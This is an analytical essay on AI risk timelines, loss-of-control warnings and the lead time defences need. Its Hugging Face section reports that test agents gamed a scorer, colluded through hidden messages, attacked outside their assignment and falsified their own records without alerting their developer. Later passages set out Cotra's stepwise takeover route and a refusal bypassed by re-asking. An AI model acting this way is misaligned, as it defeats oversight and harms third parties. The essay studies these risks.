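Patel (2026) accepts part of the sceptical case in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, saying that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can acquire every human ability, including managing other AIs. If it can, slow-moving staff would no longer hold back an organisation, but a trial of a drug's effects over five years would still take five years.

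People who agree on AI's capabilities can thus disagree widely about its consequences. METR (2025) noted such disagreement and ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In the survey, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how society would change in several hypothetical scenarios in which AI research speeds up. One or two people can shift the median in groups that small, so the pilot is better for finding where experts disagree than for providing numerical forecasts.

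The bottleneck argument has a more serious limit for assessing catastrophic risk, because attackers do not need institutions to change. Slow institutions delay new medicines and the replacement of workers, but the hackers who used Claude Code for spying in 2025 did not have to persuade a regulator or retrain a workforce. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence. Their position gives good reason to expect AI's economic effects to arrive later than a capability forecast suggests, but it is much less reassuring about misuse.

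### Which forecasts can change an assessment horizon

A forecast should affect the choice of horizon when it gives a date for a capability that a particular danger requires. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An assessor who thinks loss of control would follow the automation of AI research should watch the date for this system, along with Patel's and Kokotajlo's dates. The panel's date for AGI is less relevant to this danger, because AGI as the panel defines it must excel in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost, and a system could become dangerous without meeting either condition.

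The assessor also needs the chance that the capability arrives within the horizon, which a median does not give. An assessment that runs to the end of 2039 stops more than a decade before the 2026 experts' median, but their answers imply a 20% chance of AGI within that period. If AGI arrived five years before the end of the period, and a catastrophe then had a 1% chance of happening each year, the risk over those five years would be about 4.9%. With the experts' 20% chance of arrival, this adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk. With a 70% chance, it adds about 3.4 points. An assessor who left this risk out because the median falls after 2039 would be counting it as zero.

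A new median forecast justifies changing the assessment only if the question and the respondents are comparable with the old ones. Repeated answers from the same people, like those of the 264 panelists, are better evidence than the difference between two unrelated surveys. If events have overtaken a forecast, that is a good reason to review the assessment sooner, even before there is a new forecast date.

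Other results do not show when harm will occur. The panel's ratings on Silver's scale measure the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a policy preference and includes no date. AI Impacts' dates for the automation of every occupation are estimates of when machines could do the work, so they do not show when people will lose their jobs.

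Dates for AGI also have no bearing on harms that existing systems already cause. If the panel's median moved from 2050 to 2035, the assessor might need to reassess loss of control, but the estimate for voice-clone fraud over the next three years should stay the same.

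## Judging claims that loss of control is close

In September 2026 several people at or close to the leading AI companies warned that AI might escape human control, or kill everyone, within years or even months. Earlier warnings had usually given a distant date or none. The new warnings differ in the outcome they predict, its timing and its probability, and press reports often mixed them up.

### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

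Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*).

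Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that evening that Coxon was correct. Marcus (2026) reproduces the reply in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, including the sentence "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger later added that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

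Coxon gave a date but no probability, and Hubinger gave a probability for a longer period. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two into a claim neither had made. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by applying "this decade" to warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and a third researcher together. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used both "within the decade" and "within the next decade" for Hubinger's estimate. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, used Hubinger's period but attributed the warning to Coxon.

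### How the period changes the annual probability

The table takes Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% and spreads it evenly over each period.

| Period for a 10% chance | Length from September 2026 | Constant annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| To September 2036 (Hubinger's words) | 10 years | 1.05% |
| To the end of 2030 | 4.3 years | 2.4% |
| To the end of 2029 | 3.3 years | 3.1% |

The misreading therefore doubles or triples the annual probability. Small differences in probability matter because so many lives are at stake. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, the first two rows of the table differ by more than 100 million expected deaths a year.

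Hubinger did not say that the risk was the same every year, and probably does not think so, because he has called the risk from present models low. If the annual probability started at about 0.01% and doubled every year, it would add up to 10% over the decade but only 0.2% by the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and the danger was greatest just afterwards, most of the 10% would fall before 2031. Hubinger's sentence fits both patterns, so an assessor with a five-year horizon cannot derive a five-year figure from it and would have to ask for one.

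### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, announced on 9 September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His main reason is that AI may soon do all the research that improves AI. Each improvement would then supply more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the capabilities for this within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years.

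He had long expected gradual and fairly safe progress, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A warning from someone who used to be calmer is more informative than another from someone who has always been alarmed. But his new view is still one person's judgement. It depends on a feedback loop, and he calls the evidence for that loop very uncertain.

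Christiano gave estimates of AI risk in a public lecture in November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10% for a takeover next year. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes two others. Christiano put the chance that misaligned AI prevents people from living normally within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage, at "maybe 20 percent". He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He attached no period to the coin flip, but Wilkins applies it to "the next year or so" in the opening sentence, which makes the warning sound five times as severe as the 10% estimate.

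Even that 10% is almost ten times Hubinger's yearly average. The two figures are compatible, because AI could take over without killing everyone and Hubinger gave only a lower limit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The warnings came soon after an incident that made loss of control look less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on a hacking benchmark, using tens of thousands of AI agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and that agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some of them discovered that they could leave messages for other agents. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging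 Face, which hosts AI models.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not in fact switched on that check. One agent assigned work to many others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

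Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and carried on. Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small tests that were easy to notice. Greenblatt writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

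METR's account is the best available, but it has gaps. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation covered the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either of these. They also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

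### Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months

Anthropic's chief executive used the incident to argue for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.
2. In July a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
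3. A group that was just as misaligned but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage.
4. At the present pace, agents could have the necessary capabilities in 6 to 12 months. Such a group might then be able to take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first step has some independent support, since METR found faster progress inside Anthropic and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. It is less clear whether the acceleration will last. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that shortages of chips and good data limit how much models can improve. He sees no plausible way for a model to improve itself beyond human control.

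At METR's latest doubling time, agents could complete tasks about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after twelve. Nobody knows whether a tenfold increase would take agents from attacking one company to controlling the internet. Amodei calls his forecast "my worry" and does not show a calculation. He predicts what agents could do but does not give a probability that they will do it.

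The forecast also assumes several changes in behaviour and circumstances besides greater skill.

| Observed in July 2026 | Needed for the forecast disaster |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents attacked one company | Agents break into a large share of the world's computers |
| They wanted a passing score on a test | They want lasting control, or pursue some other goal that leads to it |
| They worked together for a few days while OpenAI was running them | They keep operating after people try to stop them |
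| They made small, obvious changes to records | They hide large operations from human investigators |
| They caused very little economic damage | They cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

Most worryingly, many separate agents cooperated towards a goal that no person had given them, on a scale developers had not seen before. But the test conditions made the attack more likely. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, told the agents to hack things and given some of them tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The incident therefore does not show how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way.

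Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, makes a similar forecast in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She thinks that within six months of late August, agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running covertly inside an AI company. She also writes that the incident "feels like" more than half of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to start a rogue deployment. She describes a takeover as something that could plausibly follow, though some readers thought she was predicting one within six months.

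### What should be visible by September 2027

Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from about March to September 2027. By then, agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet but never do it, because developers fixed the misalignment or kept the most capable models under close watch. Whether a takeover happens is therefore not enough to judge the forecast. If the forecast is right, though, tests and investigations should show several changes before the period ends.

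| Ability or behaviour | Evidence for the forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Agents get into many different networks from outside, although people are defending them | Agents still need a foothold, or fail once defenders respond |
| Staying in | Agents regain access after defenders remove them | Defenders shut them out within hours or days |
| Running independently | Agents obtain computing power and continue without their developer | They stop when the developer ends the test |
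| Hiding | Investigators find large operations that monitoring missed | Monitoring catches agents early, including in deliberate trials |
| Misalignment | Newer models still form unsanctioned groups in conditions like those of July | They report the problem or stop, in tests by outsiders |

The list partly follows Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which names the abilities AI would need for doomsday to be possible, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Amodei's scenario requires both the capabilities and the misalignment, so strong results in the first four rows would be weaker evidence that loss of control is close if the last row improved.

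By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network had supplied some evidence on the first row. But the test had no human defenders and gave the model some initial access, so it does not show that agents can get in from outside or stay in after somebody notices them.

Outsiders may not see the evidence even if it exists. METR could investigate in July because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Cotra warns that future groups of agents could conceal their actions better and that companies could play down problems, so the next warning sign may be less clear. A lack of reported incidents would be reassuring only if independent investigators had enough access to find any that occurred.

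A year without a takeover would be even weaker evidence about Christiano's 10% figure. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the true risk of takeover over the next year is 10% or 0.1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the assessor's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Test results can change the estimate much more, and sooner.

### The gap between damage and extinction

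Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, wrote his reply after Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that many people in these companies sincerely hold such fears, but doubts that their technical expertise extends to how the world works. He thinks machines are not trying to take over and will not be soon. Even if superintelligent machines did try, he argues, somebody would still need to explain how that would lead to every human's death, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

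Hubinger's posts do not supply one, as GDN Online pointed out. A year earlier, Vermeer (2025) had argued in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people assume. Amodei's scenario also falls far short of extinction. Its hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would pass the financial threshold for catastrophe in the Delphi study of 24 risks, but it includes no deaths. People might well die if hospitals and power stations lost their computers, but almost everyone would survive.

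This is a good objection to treating Amodei's date as a date for extinction. It works less well against Christiano, because he warned of irreversible loss of control, which could happen while most people remained alive. Cotra also describes fairly specifically how a takeover might happen. Agents would set up a hidden deployment in an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and bring newer models into the group. The company would gradually hand over its work to them. Governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same systems, and the agents could then seize power by force.

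Cotra's account answers the complaint that nobody has described a mechanism, but each of its six steps could fail. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance. At 50% per step, it would have less than 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how moderate disagreement about each step can lead to large disagreement about the total. The sequence would also take time, since a company has to delegate its work and governments have to become dependent, so the later steps are less likely than the first to happen within a single year.

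Marcus doubts that AI will cause extinction, but in October he predicted that it would lead to deaths and said that letting companies police themselves was not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Das, who thinks existential risk gets disproportionate attention, finds it more plausible that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon and cause massive destruction. Both sceptics therefore accept that a disaster could happen soon, but reject a particular cause, a particular outcome, or both.

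Other critics object to the numbers themselves. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public hears "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job and takes it for an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. He is right that the figure is not a measurement. But readers could notice that the press had misdated Hubinger's claim because it came with a number and a period. "Meaningful risk" in "the very near term" was much harder to check until Christiano put 10% and a year on it.

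In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement. That prediction failed, which is a reason for caution about insiders who feel that something enormous is about to happen. But the AI Security Institute's published trend for hacking, which was based on test results rather than impressions, was too slow by more than a year. An assessor who discounts every early date because some have been wrong would have missed this faster progress.

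### The interests of the people giving the warnings

Many critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. As Axios summarises it, the charge is that they are hype meant to raise the companies' valuations and bring in regulation that would favour the biggest firms. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Marcus does not accuse the researchers of lying, but argues that a decade of such talk has drawn billions of dollars to the companies and made them dangerously powerful.

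Coxon is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because he gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers have also said on video that their fears are sincere. According to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning to investors is weak evidence, since companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

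Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but sincere people can be wrong, and several similar warnings from one company may partly reflect colleagues adopting each other's views. The companies' researchers do see models before release, which is one advantage they have over outsiders.

A speaker's motives matter least when outsiders can check the facts. Amodei might gain commercially from describing an incident at a rival company, but the number of agents and messages comes from METR, which received free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. His forecast of 6 to 12 months has no such independent check. An assessor can reasonably accept his account of the July incident in full and give the forecast much less weight.

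Wilkins also questions why Christiano would join the board of a company whose products he thinks might wipe out humanity. Christiano said in his original statement that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. People may disagree about whether that is a good plan, but joining for that reason is consistent with believing the danger is real.

### Whether calendar time still separates the dangers

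The warnings give early dates to several different events, and only some of them are catastrophes.

| Source | Event | Period | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Agents can set up a hidden deployment | Six months from late August 2026 | "Likely" |
| Amodei | Agents can take over the internet | 6 to 12 months from September 2026 | None |
| Christiano | AI takeover | The next year | About 10% |
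| Christiano | Normal life becomes impossible, or worse | Within a year of November 2026 | About 20% |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | More than 10% |

Someone who accepts Christiano's figures cannot put present harms in a one-year assessment and loss of control in a later one. Even a sceptic would have to be extremely sure the figures are wrong to leave loss of control out of the one-year assessment. Suppose an assessor gives 10% weight to Christiano's 10%, 30% weight to an annual risk of 1%, and 60% weight to an annual risk of 0.01%. The combined chance of a takeover in the next year is then about 1.3%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the view the assessor thinks least likely. The assessor would have to be more than 99.9% certain that Christiano is wrong to get the combined chance below 0.01%,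 even if the risk were zero on every other view.

That kind of certainty is hard to justify when the people who study the question disagree so much. Giving the warnings full weight would be just as hard to justify, since the evidence for the most alarming steps consists of extrapolation and personal judgement. A forecast of an early date also does not remove the need for a long horizon. If Marcus is right that superintelligence will come eventually but not soon, an assessment that covers only one year will miss most of the risk.

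Calendar time can still help order loss-of-control events. A damaging attack by misaligned agents requires fewer things to go wrong than a permanent takeover, which requires fewer than extinction. An assessor who estimates how likely each event is in each year could include such an attack alongside fraud and ordinary cybercrime in next year's assessment without implying that extinction is equally close.

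## Comparing arrival dates with the time defences need

A danger that is years away can need action sooner than one that is months away, because some defences take much longer to build than others. The latest safe starting date for a defence is

S = A + L − D

A is the date the dangerous capability arrives, L is the delay before attackers can use it, and D is the time the defence takes. The dates and durations in this example are invented.

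| | Automated phone fraud | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives | January 2028 | January 2032 |
| Delay before attackers get it | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time the defence takes | 3 months | 7 years |
| Latest safe start | April 2028 | July 2025 |

Work on the pathogen was already overdue in 2026, while work on the fraud can wait until 2028. Someone who schedules the work by arrival date will nevertheless begin with the fraud.

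If the arrival date is a median, following the formula gives only an even chance of finishing in time. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. If a defence against loss of control takes ten years and has to be ready when AGI arrives, work that starts in 2047 has a 50% chance of finishing too late. To cut that chance to 20%, work has to start in 2029.

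### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely.

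Toner thinks that goal is unrealistic because, although training the best model in the world costs more each year, matching any fixed level of performance soon becomes much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

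Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a time, which increases L. Researchers can also forecast a capability before any model has it, so that defenders start earlier. A forecast can reveal the latest safe starting date before that date has passed, although it does not change the date.

The open-weight lag is the longest delay a defender can count on, since some attackers can get a capable model without waiting for an open-weight one. The hackers who used Claude Code for spying in 2025 did not need an open-weight model, and a government might steal a closed one. Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument. When control is lost, the danger comes from the developer's own system, so L is zero. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

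### The lag of open-weight models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the buffer for cyberattacks. The best open-weight model AISI had tested by July 2026 was GLM-5.2, released in June. It did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on simulated networks. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

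AISI is more confident in its result for short tasks than in its result for simulated networks, because it has only a few of those networks. It also thinks its methods slightly underestimate open-weight models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a different measure, Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, and found that a newer model, GLM-5.3, had a lag close to the top of AISI's range.

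Attackers who wait for an open-weight model may also pay less. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, it cost $1.19. That model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

Suppose a hospital group needs 12 months to replace its outdated computers and divide its network into sections that an intruder cannot easily move between. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, it must start 5 to 8 months before the first closed model has the capability it is defending against. With the 2025 lag, it could have waited until 2 to 6 months before.

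Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's eight-hour hacking tasks in April 2026, so work on a defence that takes 12 months to put in place against a model of that level had to start between August and November 2025. AISI's November 2025 doubling time implied that models would reach that level in January 2029, so a hospital group that relied on it would have planned to start between May and August 2028.

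### Whether open-weight models reached the April 2026 level

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model should have made that jump between August and November 2026.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, according to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Kimi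 K3 therefore fell short of Mythos Preview but was roughly level with Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In 41 tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models gained it in 20 of the 41 tests on average.

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares its performance on three new networks with that of an Anthropic model from June. Faisal (2026) gives the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

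| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (model starts inside) | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (model starts outside) | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

An open-weight model therefore probably reached the April level within the expected period, though towards the end of it. The weights came out about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some uncertainty remains because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, not with Mythos Preview. The conclusion assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which is likely, since AISI takes Mythos 5 to represent the best closed models of June. AISI also did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro on writing exploits, where its predecessor had been weakest.

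The same calculation applies to Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so if the lag holds, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. AISI expects the best closed models of late 2026 to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. A hospital group that began its 12-month project in December 2026 would finish in December 2027, 8 to 11 months after the projected January to April window. It might not be attacked in that time, but it would have to rely on its other protections.

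### Defences that take years

Many defences take much longer than 12 months. Anthropic (2026) argues in a June policy framework that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". It does not give a figure for each, but Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. The other durations in this table are invented, and every row uses the lag of 4 to 7 months.

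| Defence | Time needed | Latest start, relative to the first capable closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an urgent software fix | 1 month | 3 to 6 months after |
| Rebuilding a hospital group's network | 12 months | 5 to 8 months before |
| Passing and enforcing a law on DNA screening | 3 years | About 2½ years before |
| Getting a new antiviral drug approved | 7 to 8 years | About 6½ to 7½ years before |

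AISI measured the lag only for hacking and warns against applying it to other capabilities. This hardly matters for the antiviral, because even if the lag in biology were two years, work would have to begin at least five years before the capability arrived. The hospital group, by contrast, gets between a third and more than half of the time it needs from the lag.

Vaccines are more complicated because nobody can finish a vaccine against a new pathogen before identifying it. Companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, but they drew on decades of earlier research, and making enough doses for the world took longer. Governments can build capacity beforehand, and Anthropic recommends adaptable manufacturing plants, stocks of ingredients and clinical trial plans agreed in advance. Several years of such preparation might save only months in an outbreak, but the disease would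 be spreading during those months.

Screening DNA orders takes less new technology. Many suppliers already check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen, so most of the delay comes from making the rest do so. Anthropic wants a legal requirement that covers suppliers and the makers of benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Once AI could help half of non-experts make influenza virus, each year without both compulsory screening and safeguards on AI models would add about 0.85 percentage points to the total risk of a large epidemic, based on figures from the 2025 biosecurity survey.

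Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. If she was right, and Anthropic was right to place Mythos 5.1 above its threshold for such help, the latest safe starting date has passed for every biological defence that takes several years. An assessor can then estimate how much risk each further month of delay would add, instead of when to begin.

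### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when a capability advances faster than the research on its dangers. If they act early, they may waste money or write a useless rule into law, but if they wait for proof, it may come too late for a defence to work.

Amodei connects this to the older Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until those effects are hard to manage. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic took seriously the risk of acting too early. It expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell how, or how to test for the danger, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real problem. The company instead supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and incidents. By June 2026 Amodei thought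 the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and feared that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

The argument that acting too early is worse than acting too late is strongest for measures that restrict what people may do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI but notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. If Toner is right that matching a given model gets cheaper over time, AI has no equally durable bottleneck. A government could therefore spend heavily and restrict people's freedom for controls that soon stop working.

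The case that waiting is worse is that some of its consequences cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or restore the safeguards that users remove. The proof that a risk is real may also be the attack itself. Anthropic argues that governments that wait for perfect policy will have none "during a critical period", when the most severe risks are in view but have not yet caused harm.

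Whether acting too early costs more than acting too late depends heavily on how long the defence takes to build. Suppose a defence costs $20 billion and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If it is, attackers have a 5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the defence halves that chance. A government that builds the defence now has an 80% chance of wasting the $20 billion, an expected loss of $16 billion. A government that waits until attackers have the capability will learn whether the danger is real, but will be unprotected while it builds the defence. Each year of building adds an expected $5 billion in damage (20% × 5% × ½ × $1 trillion).

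If the defence takes one year, waiting is therefore cheaper, costing $5 billion compared with $16 billion for acting early. If it takes five years, waiting costs $25 billion and acting early is cheaper. The costs are equal at 3.2 years. If half the spending would be useful anyway, as stockpiled respirators would be in a natural pandemic, the expected waste from acting early falls to $8 billion and the break-even point to 1.6 years. On these assumptions, a measure that costs $100 billion and has no other use would have to take 16 years for acting early to make sense.

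Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of a possible surge in cyber incidents. The NCSC's evidence was a surge in discoveries of software flaws, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The maintainers of Linux, for example, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and use on a huge scale. If the warning proves wrong, organisations that acted on it will mostly have fixed flaws they should have fixed anyway.

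### Time that each response buys or uses

Governments and companies can change any term of the formula by delaying the capability, delaying its spread, or building defences sooner and faster.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, made an early case for building defences. They argued that controlling which systems companies develop becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Spending on resilience uses the time available, and some of it shortens D, but it does not postpone the danger. Anthropic proposes, for instance, that governments fund cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. It also suggests a reserve of slow-to-manufacture electrical control equipment, so that a power company could recover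 sooner from a destructive attack.

The framework does not give the cost of these measures or the order in which to pursue them, and Anthropic concedes that plans for resilience to loss of control are less developed. Its suggestions for that risk include ways to detect and shut down AI systems that have escaped their developers' control. D for loss of control is therefore unknown, so delaying the work is hard to justify.

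Amodei expects biological risks to follow cyber risks soon, with serious risks from AI's autonomy perhaps "not far behind". That order is a poor schedule for work on defences, because biological defences generally take longer than cyber defences. Work on them should often start first, even if the danger comes second. In the June essay, Amodei advised governments to design policies for dangers that were already emerging and to lay the foundations for a faster response to later ones. Three months after that essay, he warned that misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If that warning is even roughly right, three months was far too little time to lay those foundations.

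Amodei's plan for pacing AI development is meant to give defences more time by delaying the arrival date (A). It has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes turning parts of the plan into law, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

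A slower pace directly gives a developer more time to guard against loss of control, but it may not help against misuse if only the leading companies slow down. Suppose a closed model would have gained a capability in January 2028 and an open-weight model in June. If the closed developers wait a year while the open-weight developers carry on, attackers still get the capability in June 2028, and defenders lose the five months in which only they would have had it. Slowing the leading companies works better if open-weight developers depend on them. There is some sign that they do, since Anthropic wants companies to report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on a rival model's answers.

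*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a different way to slow down, which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In principle this is the most direct solution to the timing problem, because the next capability could not arrive until the defence was ready.

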